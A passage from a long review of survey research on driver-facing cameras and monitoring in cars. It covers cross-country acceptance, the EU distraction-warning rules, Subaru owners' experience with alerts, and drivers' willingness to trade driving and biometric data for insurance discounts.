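The full gap in intention is 0.806 points, of which less than 0.1 is attributable to country after adjusting for acceptance. Before adjustment, country accounts for about 7% of the variation in intention and about 9% of the variation in acceptance. Differences between people within each country are far larger. But Öztürk and colleagues go too far in suggesting that tailoring a campaign to each country might bring only marginal benefits, because a company selling such a car in France would face the whole 0.8-point gap, including the part attributed to acceptance.

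Age explains a little of China's lead. The Chinese respondents were 36 years old on average, compared with 45 to 49 elsewhere, and younger drivers were generally more willing. Based on the overall link between age and intention, the 12-year difference from France would account for only about 0.12 points. A habit of agreeing with everything doesn't explain the lead, since Chinese drivers scored slightly below average on concerns.

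Chinese drivers may object less to being recorded than to having the images sold. Of the nine groups, they were the least bothered by having their faces recorded (3.08) and the least convinced that hackers could easily get in (3.09). But they were about as worried as Germans that the manufacturer would sell the images (3.37 and 3.39).

British drivers were the most likely to expect the system to be annoying, at 3.37, compared with 2.48 in China. This 0.88-point gap is larger than the one between China and France on intention. The statement about annoyance is one of those left out of the final model.

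### Five kinds of driver

Averages can hide groups of people with very different views. In *Does acceptance of driver monitoring systems differ across countries?* (*Accident Analysis and Prevention*, 2026), Öztürk, Madigan and Lehtonen looked for such groups among the same 9,025 drivers. They used latent profile analysis to group drivers with similar combinations of acceptance, concerns and intention. They settled on five groups, which they named Enthusiasts, Somewhat enthusiastic, Moderate, Sceptical and Resistant.

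The two enthusiastic profiles were more common in China. Sceptical and Resistant drivers were over-represented in France, the United Kingdom and Sweden. Older drivers and women were more likely than others to be Resistant. A group can be over-represented in a profile that contains only a minority of its members, so these results do not mean that most French drivers or most women reject monitoring.

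The result for women seems to conflict with the earlier model, in which gender made almost no difference to intention (0.007 points). As with countries, the explanation is that the model compares men and women with the same acceptance and concern scores, while the profiles are built from those scores. If women rate the system as less useful or worry more about it, that difference will appear in the profiles but largely disappear from the model.

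Acceptance falls with age (a correlation of −0.179), but concerns rise only slightly (0.059). Doubts about the system's usefulness and reliability seem to hold older drivers back more than fears about their data do, so a campaign that only promised them better privacy might achieve little.

### Faces, brainwaves and heartbeats

Chu and colleagues varied the kind of monitoring, which the nine-country survey did not. They randomly assigned 486 Chinese drivers to one of four systems, which monitored drivers through images of the face, electrical activity of the brain, electrical activity of the heart, or the behaviour of the vehicle. Each participant read a short introduction to the system and how it collected data, then rated it on a scale from 1 to 7.

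Chu and colleagues found no significant difference between the four systems in privacy concern or in how sensitive people thought the data were, even though one system measured brain activity and another used vehicle data. Drivers preferred the system based on vehicle behaviour because they considered it more useful and more trustworthy. With only about 120 people per system, the study could have missed small differences in concern, but it would probably have detected a very large one.

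The randomly assigned descriptions therefore changed how useful and trustworthy the monitoring seemed, but worry about data stayed much the same. This fits the finding from nine countries that the two attitudes are largely separate.

Drivers in the study who were more concerned about privacy were less accepting but, surprisingly, those who thought the data more sensitive were more accepting. They may have assumed that intimate measurements are also more informative, but the study doesn't test this.

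Chu and colleagues conclude that Chinese drivers generally view monitoring favourably and worry less about privacy and data security. The nine-country results support the first claim better than the second, since Chinese drivers were more concerned overall than drivers in France, Japan and Sweden.

### What the European rule requires

Europeans no longer have a simple choice about whether to buy a car with monitoring. The EU has phased in the distraction warning, first for newly approved models from 7 July 2024 and then, as the European Commission confirmed, for all new cars and vans from 7 July 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) gives makers of special-purpose vehicles and of models built in small numbers two more years.

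EU law addresses several of the worries in the survey. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) bars drowsiness and distraction warning systems from continuously recording or keeping more data than they need. The data must remain in a closed loop and "shall not be accessible or made available to third parties at any time". The systems must delete the data immediately after processing. A manufacturer that sold an insurer the facial images from a distraction warning system would break the law.

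Öztürk and colleagues did not tell their respondents about these limits. European drivers' worry about the sale of images may therefore reflect ignorance of the law or doubt that companies will obey it. Only ignorance would be easy to fix with better information. Researchers could test which explanation is right by telling a random half of respondents about the limits.

The protection also covers only the two warning systems. The system in the survey, which judges whether a driver can take over from an automated car, comes closer to what the regulation calls driver availability monitoring. The article on that equipment does not repeat the ban on giving data to third parties, although general EU data protection law still applies. The rule against identifying the driver applies to the distraction warning, and doesn't in itself stop a carmaker from offering face recognition as a separate feature.

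The European Commission's technical rules let manufacturers decide whether drivers can switch off only the warning, only the system, or either one until the next start. If drivers can switch off only the warning, the camera keeps monitoring them after the beeping stops. That would satisfy someone who finds the alerts annoying, but not someone who objects to being monitored.

The alerts are meant to be hard to ignore. The car must show a visual warning and add a sound, a vibration or both, and it may intensify them until the driver looks up. Unlike the car in the survey, it does not have to brake or stop. The rule is also much milder than the American plan for cars that can prevent an impaired person from driving.

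How much the warning annoys drivers will depend largely on how often it is wrong. Manufacturers must design the system to minimize false alarms. But in the official spot checks, the test driver wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no beard, unless the manufacturer allows them. Manufacturers should also provide evidence that the system works for the range of drivers they specify, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* of 13 July 2023. The regulation describes the existing technology as relatively immature and limits the present rule to long periods of looking away. The Commission intends to adopt further requirements by July 2027. These may cover repeated short glances away from the road and drivers who are looking at the road but thinking about something else. Detecting that kind of inattention would require the car to infer much more about the driver's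 state of mind.

### Reactions since July 2026

Early press reports describe the views of specialists rather than ordinary drivers, and they differ on how privacy advocates reacted. According to n-tv's *In Neuwagen sind nun Kameras Pflicht* (2026), even German data protection advocates were satisfied with the rule, though the beeping irritated car testers. The Next Web's *Every new EU car now needs a camera that watches the driver* reported that safety researchers welcomed the camera but privacy advocates were wary. Advocates who have read the limits on data may well be less worried than those reacting to the idea of a compulsory camera.

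The testers' complaint matters more for the survey evidence, because the acceptance model omits annoyance. Annoyance can also affect whether drivers use other assistance systems. Öztürk, in a conference talk on how drivers in different countries use such systems, describes a survey of 2,500 people in the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Spain and Poland who drove cars less than three years old. The survey covered features such as lane keeping, collision warnings and speed assistance. Almost a quarter never used these systems, and another quarter used them only sometimes. Their reasons for switching them off included "too many alerts".

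Lane keeping, which steers a drifting car back towards its lane, has been particularly unpopular. In a European study by FIA Region I, a group of motoring clubs, nearly a third of drivers did not use it and another third turned it off. Many drivers considered it unreliable. Drivers could respond the same way to a distraction warning that sounds at the wrong moment, though neither survey covered cameras that watch the driver.

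Acceptance in the FIA study appeared strongest where drivers were well informed and the roads suited the technology. Denmark had the highest satisfaction and use, partly, according to the study, because drivers there were more familiar with the technology. Öztürk and colleagues did not ask their 9,025 respondents whether they had ever driven a car with a monitoring system, so they could not test whether familiarity also improves attitudes to the camera.

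## Subaru owners who live with a driver-facing camera

Most of the 3,475 Subaru owners whom Cox and colleagues surveyed in September 2024 had plenty of experience with a driver monitoring system. Three quarters drove the car daily or on most days, usually with the camera on. They were judging alerts they had heard, whereas the drivers in the nine-country survey had only a paragraph of text to judge. However, Subaru owners aren't representative of all drivers, and those who replied may differ from other Subaru owners.

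### How DriverFocus works

The infrared camera sits above the infotainment screen and tracks the driver's eyes and head. The distraction alert consists of three beeps and a message, and it may come sooner if there is an obstacle ahead. It stays silent while the turn signal is on or the car is in reverse, because the driver has good reason to look to the side or behind.

To detect drowsiness, the camera follows blinking and eye closure. There are three warnings, and the choice depends on how long the eyes are closed and for what share of the time:

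- a single beep with the message "take a break";
- five beeps with the message "stay alert";
- the same "stay alert" message with continual beeping until the camera detects open eyes.

The warnings normally escalate in that order, but the car can go straight to the continual beeping if the camera can't find open eyes.

About 86% of the owners had set up a profile, which lets the car recognise their face and adjust the seat and other settings. That is a high share for face recognition in a car, though these owners got a convenience in return.

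Owners can turn the monitoring off on the touchscreen or, in some models, with a switch near the steering column. But it usually turns back on at the next start unless they have turned it off in a profile and the car recognises them. A driver who dislikes the camera for privacy reasons must therefore either let it identify them or turn it off on every trip.

### What owners say it does for them

Among the 3,246 owners who used the system at least rarely, 64% agreed that it encouraged them to be a safer or better driver, and 63% that it helped them avoid distractions. Only 43% said they looked away from the road less. The distraction alert is meant to keep drivers' eyes on the road, so some owners apparently felt like safer drivers without noticing any such change in their behaviour.

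Nineteen percent believed that an alert had helped them avoid a crash, while 63% had received alerts but never when they were at risk of one. Subaru (2025) announced the results under a headline that nearly two-thirds of drivers say the system "makes them safer drivers and avoids crashes". The headline is fair about safer driving but overstates the share who believed the system had helped them avoid a crash, which was 19%. Far more owners (82%) agreed that the system *can* help prevent crashes, but this is an opinion about the technology, not a report of their own experience.

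The owners who usually drove with the system on viewed it very differently from the 419 who used it sometimes, rarely or never.

| Opinion | Usually on | Sometimes or less |
|---|---|---|
| The system can help prevent crashes | 85% | 58% |
| It is a good idea for all drivers | 83% | 52% |
| The alerts help drivers pay attention | 82% | 50% |
| The alerts come too soon | 26% | 51% |
| The alerts are too loud | 5% | 21% |
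| The alerts are annoying | 41% | 67% |
| The alerts are distracting | 25% | 57% |

Half of the people who mostly drove without the system (right-hand column) still thought it was a good idea for everyone. They complained more about the alerts than about the principle of monitoring. In the left-hand column, 41% found the alerts annoying but kept the system on. Cox and colleagues take this as a sign that drivers will put up with some annoyance if they think they benefit. That is plausible, but the default setting also plays a part.

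### Why some owners turn it off

Of the owners with a profile, 4% had turned off monitoring in that profile, and 133 of them explained why. They could give more than one reason. The most common reasons were too many alerts (41%) and annoyance (40%), followed by distraction (21%). Only 8%, about 11 people, mentioned privacy.

Cox and colleagues put the question only to owners who had registered a profile and then turned the monitoring off in it. They didn't ask the 11% of owners without a profile, about 380 people, some of whom may have skipped registration because they didn't want the car to recognise their face. The 8% therefore describes privacy concern among people who had already let the car register them, where it is likely to be low, and doesn't show that privacy stops mattering once people own the car.

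The figures on annoyance are more convincing. They match the table and European drivers' complaints about "too many alerts" from other assistance systems. They also add a factor that the general acceptance model from the nine-country survey left out.

### False alarms, and alarms that only seem false

Almost every user (97%) had received a distraction alert in the previous 30 days, and 28% had received ten or more. Of those who had received any, 12% felt they were not distracted on any of the occasions and another 31% felt that way most times, so 43% thought the alert was usually wrong. Yet 84% of users agreed that the system could accurately tell when a driver was looking at the road.

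These answers are compatible if owners and engineers define distraction differently. When Cox and colleagues asked what the owners had been doing during the supposed false alarms, 52% said changing lanes, 37% said looking at or adjusting the navigation, radio or climate controls, and 24% said looking at the instruments. A driver adjusting the radio may not feel distracted, but the camera correctly detects that their eyes are off the road. The exact percentages warrant some caution because the questionnaire listed these three answers, while people had to write in others, such as eating or looking at scenery, each of which only 6% mentioned.

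Lane changes are harder to judge. The alert should stay silent while the turn signal is on, so Cox and colleagues infer that many of these drivers hadn't signalled. They support this with an observational study in which only half of drivers signalled when changing lanes. The inference is reasonable, but they did not report asking the owners whether they had signalled. A driver may also check the next lane carefully without signalling, which is discourteous and often illegal, but not inattentive.

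The alerts most likely to be false alarms were those reported by 595 owners who said they rarely or never looked away when the alert sounded and did not feel distracted. Of these owners, 31% had been shifting in their seat and 13% had been touching their face or head, while 9% blamed glasses and 5% blamed glare from the sun. Any of these can hide the eyes from the camera while the driver is watching the road.

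Drowsiness warnings were less common, and owners trusted them less. Just over a third of users had received one in the previous month. Among these 1,163 people, 81% had at some point received a warning when they did not feel drowsy, and 12% (about 140 people) had received one when they were about to fall asleep. That is a large number for such a dangerous event in a survey of this size. One warning that wakes a driver at 110 km/h is probably worth five unnecessary ones, but drivers who get only unnecessary warnings have no way of knowing that.

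False alarms may also be a bigger problem than these figures suggest, because the questions about alerts went only to owners who still used the system at least rarely. The figures therefore exclude anyone who had stopped using it because of the beeping.

More accurate alerts would help, but drivers would not welcome all of them. *TriDrive* (2026) describes a small test of a research system that warns drivers about the road as well as their own attention. Twelve participants rated the timing of both this system and the driver monitoring in openpilot, a driver-assistance program. Eight preferred the research system's timing and four saw no difference. But six of twelve found the research system more annoying, and none found it less so. Participants complained of frequent warnings, loud sound and not knowing what a warning was for.

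Explaining the system to drivers may help with that last complaint. In the survey for *Evaluating Driver Perceptions of Integrated Safety Monitoring Systems for Alcohol Impairment* (2025), drivers who knew more about monitoring tended to trust it more, and those who trusted it more accepted a higher rate of false alarms. Among the Subaru owners, 70% could describe DriverFocus correctly, but 46% said they had learned to use it partly by trial and error. Cox and colleagues suggest that dealers show buyers which everyday actions set off the alert. This might persuade drivers who didn't realise that the radio counts as a distraction, but it would do little for those who know and disagree.

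The other remedy is a gentler alert. IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* (2025) proposes starting with a vibration and adding sound only after repeated signs of distraction or clear danger. IIHS, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is a research body funded by US car insurers and carried out the owner study. Lane departure systems offer some support for the proposal. According to IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention*, two manufacturers that kept visual and audible alerts had substantially lower activation rates than the others. Cox said that the new designs were "a lot less annoying" but also "a little harder to turn off", so drivers liking them more can't fully explain the higher rates.

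### Who answered the survey

Of the owners invited, 1.7% completed the survey. Respondents were 64% male, and 69% were over 60. IIHS designed the questionnaire with Subaru, which emailed the invitations, and owners who like the brand are probably more likely to open its emails.

IIHS also favours wider use of the technology. CollisionWeek's *IIHS to Add Risky Driving Detection Features to Top Safety Award Requirements* (2025) reported, three weeks after the owner study was released, that the institute planned to require driver attention systems for its highest award. The tables that Cox and colleagues published reassuringly include plenty of unflattering results, but the institute still has reason to stress the favourable ones.

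A simple calculation shows how much the low response rate could matter. Suppose that owners who seldom used the system were half as likely to answer as those who usually did. Each seldom-user in the sample then stands for twice as many owners as each regular user. Out of 100 respondents, 87 were regular users and 13 were not, so the true share of regular users would be

87 / (87 + 2 × 13) = 87 / 113 ≈ 77%.

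The 70% who wanted the system again would fall less. With 77% of owners in the group where 75% wanted it and 23% in the group where 39% did, the overall figure would be

0.77 × 75% + 0.23 × 39% ≈ 67%.

But owners' opinions of the system may affect whether they reply more directly than their use of it does. If owners who didn't want the system again were half as likely to reply as those who did, whether or not they used it, the 70% would fall to 70 / (70 + 2 × 30), or about 54%. Nobody knows whether the response rates differed this much, or even in this direction, because angry owners may be keener to reply than contented ones. Since 98% of the invited owners didn't reply, though, a factor of two is not an extreme assumption.

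The age of the sample could bias the results either way. Cox and colleagues point out that older people are less likely to drive distracted or drowsy, so they may hear fewer alerts and like the system more. But in the nine-country survey, older drivers were less accepting of monitoring than younger ones.

### Does living with the camera raise support?

Among owners, 70% wanted DriverFocus again, compared with 61% and 63% in two surveys of people who were imagining such a system. The argument that living with the system raises support for it depends on this difference.

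The 61% comes from Cox, Cicchino and colleagues (2023), in *Applying the Health Belief Model to mobile device distracted driving*. They surveyed 2,013 US drivers in February and March 2022, 70% online and 30% by phone, and matched the sample to the population by region, age and gender. Respondents rated how much they agreed that they would be interested in buying a next vehicle with a system that monitors the driver's eyes and alerts the driver "when their eyes have been off the road for too long". This statement describes the distraction alert fairly, but it doesn't mention cameras, recording or false alarms. It appeared in a 20-minute questionnaire about phone use at the wheel that also asked about injuries, fines and the danger to loved ones, which may well have made a safety device more appealing.

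The 63% comes from an online survey in which 648 American drivers, half of them aged 36 or younger, said whether they would support eye-tracking technology that alerts distracted drivers. In a test of wording in the same survey, drivers gave more support to phone settings that "help you drive without using your phone" than to settings that "prevent you from using your phone", which sounded more like a restriction (4.58 against 4.15 on a scale from 1 to 6). Softer wording made no clear difference to support for monitoring, with technology that "monitors" and "evaluates" a driver scoring 4.12 and technology that "measures" and "coaches" scoring 4.07.

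Random error would explain only about 2.6 points of the nine-point gap between 70% and 61%, given samples of 3,475 and 2,013. The main worry is that the owners had chosen a Subaru, some of them with DriverFocus as an optional extra, and people who buy a monitoring system presumably liked the idea more than average to begin with. If owners had started at 70%, exposure would have added nothing. A difference in who replied could also explain the whole gap, as calculated above. The earlier survey has a similar weakness, because more than nine in ten of the people reached by phone refused to take part.

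"Exposure" also varies with how often the system alerts the driver. A driver who hears one beep a month learns that the system is mostly quiet, while one who hears it every day may come to hate it. Cox and colleagues suspect that the few who never use the system could benefit most from it. These drivers did not necessarily oppose it at first. In the 2022 survey, people who regularly used their phones while driving supported technological measures against distraction, including monitoring, as much as everyone else did, with both groups averaging 3.75 out of 5. If they later turn such a system off, frequent alerts are a more likely reason than a prior objection to the technology.

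Trying a technology doesn't always win people over. In *Driver acceptance of partial automation after a brief exposure*, Reagan, Cicchino and Kidd (2020) had volunteers drive five vehicles with automated steering and speed control. Agreement that the automation improved the drive differed significantly between vehicles. Experience may make people like a good system more and a poor one less. If so, the Subaru result would be evidence about DriverFocus but little evidence about driver cameras in general.

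### Monitoring as a condition of automation

In the United States, most driver-facing cameras come with partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. *Consumer demand for partial driving automation and hands-free driving capability* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2023) reports a nationally representative online survey of 1,010 US drivers about partial automation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) first published the results in June 2022.

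*Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* (IIHS, 2022) reports that 80% of respondents wanted to use lane centring, which keeps the car in the middle of its lane. More preferred a version that requires hands on the wheel (36%) than a hands-free one (27%). For both versions, a majority would be comfortable with each of three kinds of monitoring: sensors in the steering wheel, a camera watching the driver's hands, and a camera aimed at the face to see where the driver is looking.

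The drivers who were most comfortable with monitoring tended to say they would feel safer knowing the car was checking that they used the feature properly. Mueller concluded that explaining the safety purpose might ease worries about privacy, but the survey doesn't show this. Feeling safer could make people comfortable with monitoring, or people who are at ease with car technology could answer both questions positively. There is some evidence for the second explanation, since the drivers who preferred hands-free steering were the most accepting of both monitoring and other vehicle technology. Some of these drivers also said they would use the freedom to do other things at the wheel, so people can apparently be comfortable with the camera without intending to use the feature properly.

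Actual users report similar behaviour. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) surveyed 604 regular users of systems from General Motors, Nissan and Tesla. All three groups said they were more likely to do things unrelated to driving when the system was on.

The drivers in the 2022 survey were more protective of their control over the car. Many who would let a camera watch their face would still rather not let the car decide when to change lanes. When asked about automatic lane changes, 45% wanted to start the change themselves and only 14% wanted the car to decide.

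These answers don't transfer directly to DriverFocus. With partial automation, monitoring comes with a feature most drivers want, and its purpose is easy to understand because the driver is still responsible while the car steers itself. DriverFocus monitors people who are doing all the driving themselves and may feel they don't need supervision.

### What a before-and-after study would need to show

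A study that surveys the same drivers before and after they get the camera would ideally start before they choose the car. Researchers could also lend everyone similar cars and randomly choose whose monitoring is on. Suppose support rose from 60% to 70% among drivers with the camera and from 60% to 66% among those without it. Only four of the ten points would be due to the camera. The other six could reflect news coverage, a pleasant new car or growing acceptance of safety technology.

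The study would need about 430 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the true figures at the end were 70% and 61%, as in Cox and colleagues' comparison. Researchers should also take the number of alerts and the times the system was on from the car's own records, since people who like a system may forget how often they silenced it. Support could rise on average but fall sharply among the drivers who hear the most alerts, who are the ones the system is meant to help.

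A test drive would be too short to show how owners feel about living with a driver-facing camera. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier four-week trial in which volunteers drove a Volvo with partial automation. In the second part of the trial, drivers were more likely to take their eyes and hands off the task when the automation was on. AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* found that after about six weeks with such automation, drivers paid less attention to the driving task on easier roads. Neither result is about attitudes to a camera, but both suggest that the habits of the first week don't last. Annoyance with the alerts could also change over time, fading as drivers learn what sets them off or growing as unnecessary alerts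 add up.

Researchers could now study this in Europe without lending anyone a car. Since July 2026, buyers there haven't been able to avoid a distraction warning by choosing a different new car, so owners no longer select themselves as Subaru's did. Researchers could survey buyers when they order a car and again after six months and a year, and do the same with similar people who buy a used car without the system. The two groups would still differ in how much money they have and perhaps in their taste for new technology, but surveying them before delivery would at least show each group's initial attitudes.

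## What drivers want in return for health, face and driving data

Most Subaru owners who let a camera watch them said it made them safer drivers. In exchange for data about the driver, carmakers and insurers also offer benefits such as heart-rate readings, self-adjusting seats and lower insurance premiums, which people value very differently.

### Health readings and face recognition

In January 2024, YouGov asked 1,110 US adults which health and wellness technologies they would like in their next car. Air quality monitoring, which measures the cabin and not the driver, was the most popular at 49%.

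| Feature | All adults | Aged 18 to 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue detection | 47% | 37% |
| Noise cancellation | 47% | 37% |
| Posture monitoring | 33% | 41% |
| Heart rate monitoring | 30% | 38% |
| Stress monitoring | 29% | 35% |
| Cleaning with ultraviolet light | 27% | 30% |

YouGov concludes that younger people are behind the demand for health technology in cars. They were keener than average on posture, heart rate and stress monitoring, but less keen on fatigue detection, which has the clearest link to safety. Among people aged 55 and over, 53% wanted fatigue detection and only 26% wanted posture monitoring.

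That is a little surprising because older drivers were less accepting of monitoring in the nine-country survey. But the system in that survey might stop the car at the roadside, whereas YouGov presented fatigue detection as one of several wellness features. YouGov's results also cover only interest, not price or where the readings would go. Someone could want a heart-rate display and still object to the manufacturer keeping the readings.

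Owners who have tried biometric features in their cars are often unimpressed. Each year, the market research company JD Power surveys tens of thousands of Americans who have had a new car for 90 days. In 2022, JD Power found that the fingerprint reader had 54.3 problems per 100 vehicles, more than any other technology in the history of the study, and an average satisfaction score of 6.08 out of 10.

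In JD Power's *Customers Favor AI-Based Technologies* (2024), based on 81,926 owners, face recognition and fingerprint readers were again unpopular. JD Power said they were meant to solve a problem owners didn't know they had, and failed to solve it. Japanese owners seem to agree. JD Power (2024) reported that face recognition was among the lowest-scoring features in Japan, both for how well it worked and for how much people wanted it.

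The following year's results suggest that unreliability accounts for much of the trouble. JD Power's *AI-Based Technologies Improve Customer Experience but Present New Challenges* (2025) reports 29.2 problems per 100 vehicles for biometric authentication and 19.4 for direct driver monitoring. Both were among the study's three most troublesome technologies. Biometric authentication covers more than fingerprint readers, so the 29.2 figure doesn't show that those readers have improved since 2022.

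None of these complaints is necessarily about privacy. An owner whose car fails to recognise them may not object to face recognition that works. Most of the Subaru owners let their car recognise them so it could adjust the seat. It is harder to persuade people to use a fingerprint reader if it only replaces a key or code that already worked.

The 68,084 owners surveyed were most satisfied with technology they barely noticed, according to Auto Remarketing's *JD Power 2026 U.S. Tech Experience Index reinforces consumer desire*. Smart ignition, for example, starts and stops the car in response to what the driver does, and it had only 2.4 problems per 100 vehicles. A camera that adjusts the mirrors could also work in the background, but a distraction warning has to get the driver's attention.

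### The pull of cheaper insurance

Many Americans have let a device monitor their driving, usually to save money. For *Prevalence and Use of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2024), Ehsani, Michael and colleagues surveyed 2,245 US adults in May and June 2022 through AmeriSpeak, a probability panel. About 10% were using a driver monitoring system, and another 9% had used one previously.

The researchers defined driver monitoring as phone apps and other devices that track "things like location, speed, and braking", so a person could count as a user without ever having had a driver-facing camera. The results are therefore better evidence about sharing driving data than about sharing images of one's face.

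Of the 440 people who had used monitoring, 61% said it got them cheaper insurance. Another 24% chose to monitor their own driving, and 8% had to use it for work. Fewer than half (49%) looked at the data frequently or occasionally, while 13% had no access to it and 13% didn't know when the system was collecting it. Most users, then, probably wanted the discount rather than information about their driving.

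Nearly half of those who had ever used monitoring had stopped. Some may have disliked it, and others may have changed insurer or reached the end of a trial period. Ehsani and colleagues did not report the reasons, which would have helped show how experience affects acceptance.

They also asked everyone in the sample what would make them use such a system:

| Condition | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
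| It gives accurate results | More likely to use it | 42% |
| It keeps driver information safe and secure | More likely to use it | 46% |
| It comes at no cost | More likely to use it | 44% |
| It reduces crash risk | Likely to use it | 77% |
| It could lower the insurance premium | Likely to use it | 80% |
| It could lead to weekly rewards for safe driving | Likely to use it | 76% |
| It could lead to prizes in a safe driving competition | Likely to use it | 70% |

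Ehsani and colleagues conclude that privacy and cost seem to matter less than safety and rewards. That conclusion is doubtful because the questions differed, as the middle column shows. For the first three conditions, people said whether each would make them *more* likely to use monitoring. For the other four, they said whether they would be likely to use it at all.

Suppose half of all drivers would happily use monitoring on any terms. Better security would make no difference to them, so the 46% would leave them out. But they would all say they were likely to use a system that might earn a discount, so the 80% would include them even though the discount had changed nothing. This also explains the odd results for cost, in which the chance of a prize seems to matter to far more people than the price does.

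The privacy condition was also rather narrow. Ehsani and colleagues worded it as keeping information "safe and secure", but a company could fully secure its database and still sell the contents to an insurer.

Comparisons among the last four conditions are more reliable. A discount and a lower risk of crashing attracted about the same share of people, as the three-point gap is within the survey's margin of error. Competition prizes were less popular than weekly rewards, perhaps because most entrants win nothing.

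The 80% overstates how many people will sign up. If 20% of adults had used monitoring and 61% of them did so for cheaper insurance, about 12% of adults had made the exchange (0.20 × 0.61 ≈ 0.12). Some of the others may never have received an offer, or the saving may have been too small. Lack of awareness doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. PropertyCasualty360's *Most connected car drivers aren't unlocking premium discounts with data* (2022) describes a survey by the data company LexisNexis Risk Solutions in which 67% of drivers knew that data from their car could lower their premium, but only 22% of those with connected cars were using it for a discount.

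Insurance also did best when drivers chose between benefits. In December 2023, YouGov surveyed 2,188 US car owners and lessees for the software company Salesforce. According to Salesforce's *Connected Car Disconnect*, these were the shares willing to trade personal data for each benefit:

- 67% for better insurance rates, such as lower rates for safer driving;
- 43% for personalisation, such as a profile that adjusts the seat, mirrors or entertainment;
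- 36% for "enhanced personal safety features".

The last figure appears to conflict with Ehsani and colleagues' finding that respondents found safety about as attractive as a discount, possibly because Salesforce's examples of safety features were alerts and real-time monitoring of the *vehicle's* health. A warning about the brakes is useful, but it's a weaker offer than a lower risk of crashing. Salesforce's headline is about drivers trading data for personalisation, which fewer than half would do.

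The same drivers were much less comfortable when Salesforce asked about particular kinds of data. While 54% were comfortable with the car collecting its own diagnostics, only 34% were comfortable with it collecting their speed and 31% their location and route history. Even fewer were comfortable with it collecting voice recordings (17%), biometrics (13%) or video (12%). Salesforce's *Connected Cars and the Data Exchange* describes biometrics as "facial and physical characteristics".

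Since 67% of drivers would trade data for cheaper insurance and only 34% were comfortable with a record of their speed, at least 33% would make the trade without being comfortable about speed data. Some of them may have imagined an insurer using only mileage or braking data. Others would presumably accept something they disliked to save money. This is one reason not to assume that everyone in a discount programme approves of monitoring.

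Most respondents (63%) said car companies should be allowed to collect personal data only from drivers who opt in. Another 32% said companies should not be allowed to collect any, and 5% said collection should be unrestricted.

### Carmakers that sold the data

Some drivers did not know their data was being shared. In March 2024, the New York Times reported that General Motors and other carmakers had been sharing records of people's driving with data brokers, including LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which supplied insurers with information about risk. After one driver's premium rose by 21%, he asked LexisNexis for his file and found details of 640 trips in his leased Chevrolet.

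The US Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of using a misleading enrolment process and of selling drivers' location and behaviour data without their informed consent. It announced a proposed order in January 2025 and finalised it a year later. The order bans the company from giving this data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. It also requires the company to get drivers' consent before collecting the data, with some exceptions.

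*American Drivers Seek Control Over Their Car Data*, from the insurance-comparison company Jerry, reports that 47% of drivers would be extremely uncomfortable if carmakers shared their car's data without their knowledge, and another 34% would be uncomfortable. Among Generation Z, 29% were comfortable with it, compared with 15% of Generation X and baby boomers.

The words "without their knowledge" make it hard not to object, so the 81% total partly reflects objections to secrecy. The result doesn't show how many would object if the carmaker asked first. Smartcar (2025), a company whose business depends on access to car data, blames the surprise premium increases on a lack of communication and says drivers are open to sharing when they can choose how their data is used. That may be true, but better communication would also have led some drivers to refuse.

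It is harder to tell whether the revelations reduced trust. S&P Global Mobility's *2025 connected car consumer survey* found vehicle owners warier of both carmakers and technology companies on data privacy. The timing fits, but privacy scandals at other companies could have had the same effect. To isolate the effect of the revelations, researchers would need answers to the same question from before March 2024 and a comparison of people who had and hadn't heard about them.

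The demand for consent, at least, predates the scandal. Three months before the New York Times article, 63% of respondents told Salesforce that collection should be opt-in, and an even earlier survey found a similar majority.

### Compulsory sensors, optional sharing

Open Roboethics Institute's *Internal Sensors* (2018) reports an online survey of 1,374 Americans, carried out with the Korea Transport Institute. The questions compared ordinary cars with semi-autonomous ones, which do much of the driving but need a person ready to take over.

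Respondents read that sensors inside a car could detect risky driving and alert the driver, and that the data could be recorded. They then ticked the sensors they would be comfortable with. For an ordinary car, 59% accepted a touch sensor that checks for hands on the wheel and 42% accepted a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention. For a semi-autonomous car, the figures were 62% and 45%. About a fifth accepted none of the sensors listed for an ordinary car, which included alcohol sensors.

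The institute says people were more comfortable with sensors that don't use video "by 34.9%" in an ordinary car. That figure is roughly the sum of two gaps of about 17 points each, one for attention sensors and one for alcohol sensors. People did prefer sensors without video, but by about half as much as the institute's figure implies. A hand sensor also detects something different from a camera, and would miss a driver who reads a phone while holding the wheel.

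The survey then presented two stories in which a driver who was texting hit a pedestrian. After the story about a semi-autonomous car, 64% said sensors should be mandatory in such cars and 16% said they should not. After the story about an ordinary car, 49% were in favour and 29% against. Both stories probably raised support for sensors, because the pedestrian might have been saved. The institute suggests that support was higher for semi-autonomous cars because Americans already expect less privacy in them. People may also blame automation for the inattention. The driver in the first story was texting because he was bored while the car did most of the driving, so it may seem that the car should provide the remedy.

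More people wanted sensors to be mandatory in semi-autonomous cars (64%) than were comfortable with having an attention camera in such a car (45%). The question about a mandate didn't name a type of sensor, so respondents may have had the touch sensor in mind. EU law now requires a distraction warning whether or not the car can drive itself, which goes further than half of these respondents wanted.

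In two more stories, drivers were tired of a beep. One put a photograph of herself in front of the camera, and the other used a clamp to imitate the pressure of her hands on the steering wheel. The institute had expected people to be more forgiving about the camera, since the driver might want privacy. But 66% thought fooling the camera should be illegal, and 67% said the same of the wheel sensor. Most people apparently saw both as safety offences, despite having a reason to sympathise with the drivers.

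Respondents were less willing to make data sharing compulsory. In the final story, a buyer could get the car only by agreeing to let the manufacturer store all its data and use them to improve safety. In response, 72% said there should be a way to refuse, and only 24% said that nobody should be able to opt out. Since 64% favoured mandatory sensors in these cars, at least 36% must have wanted both the compulsory sensor and the right to withhold its data (64 + 72 − 100). These views are compatible because a car can detect that its driver is looking at a phone, sound an alert and delete the image without sending the manufacturer any data.

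### What drivers fear, and from whom

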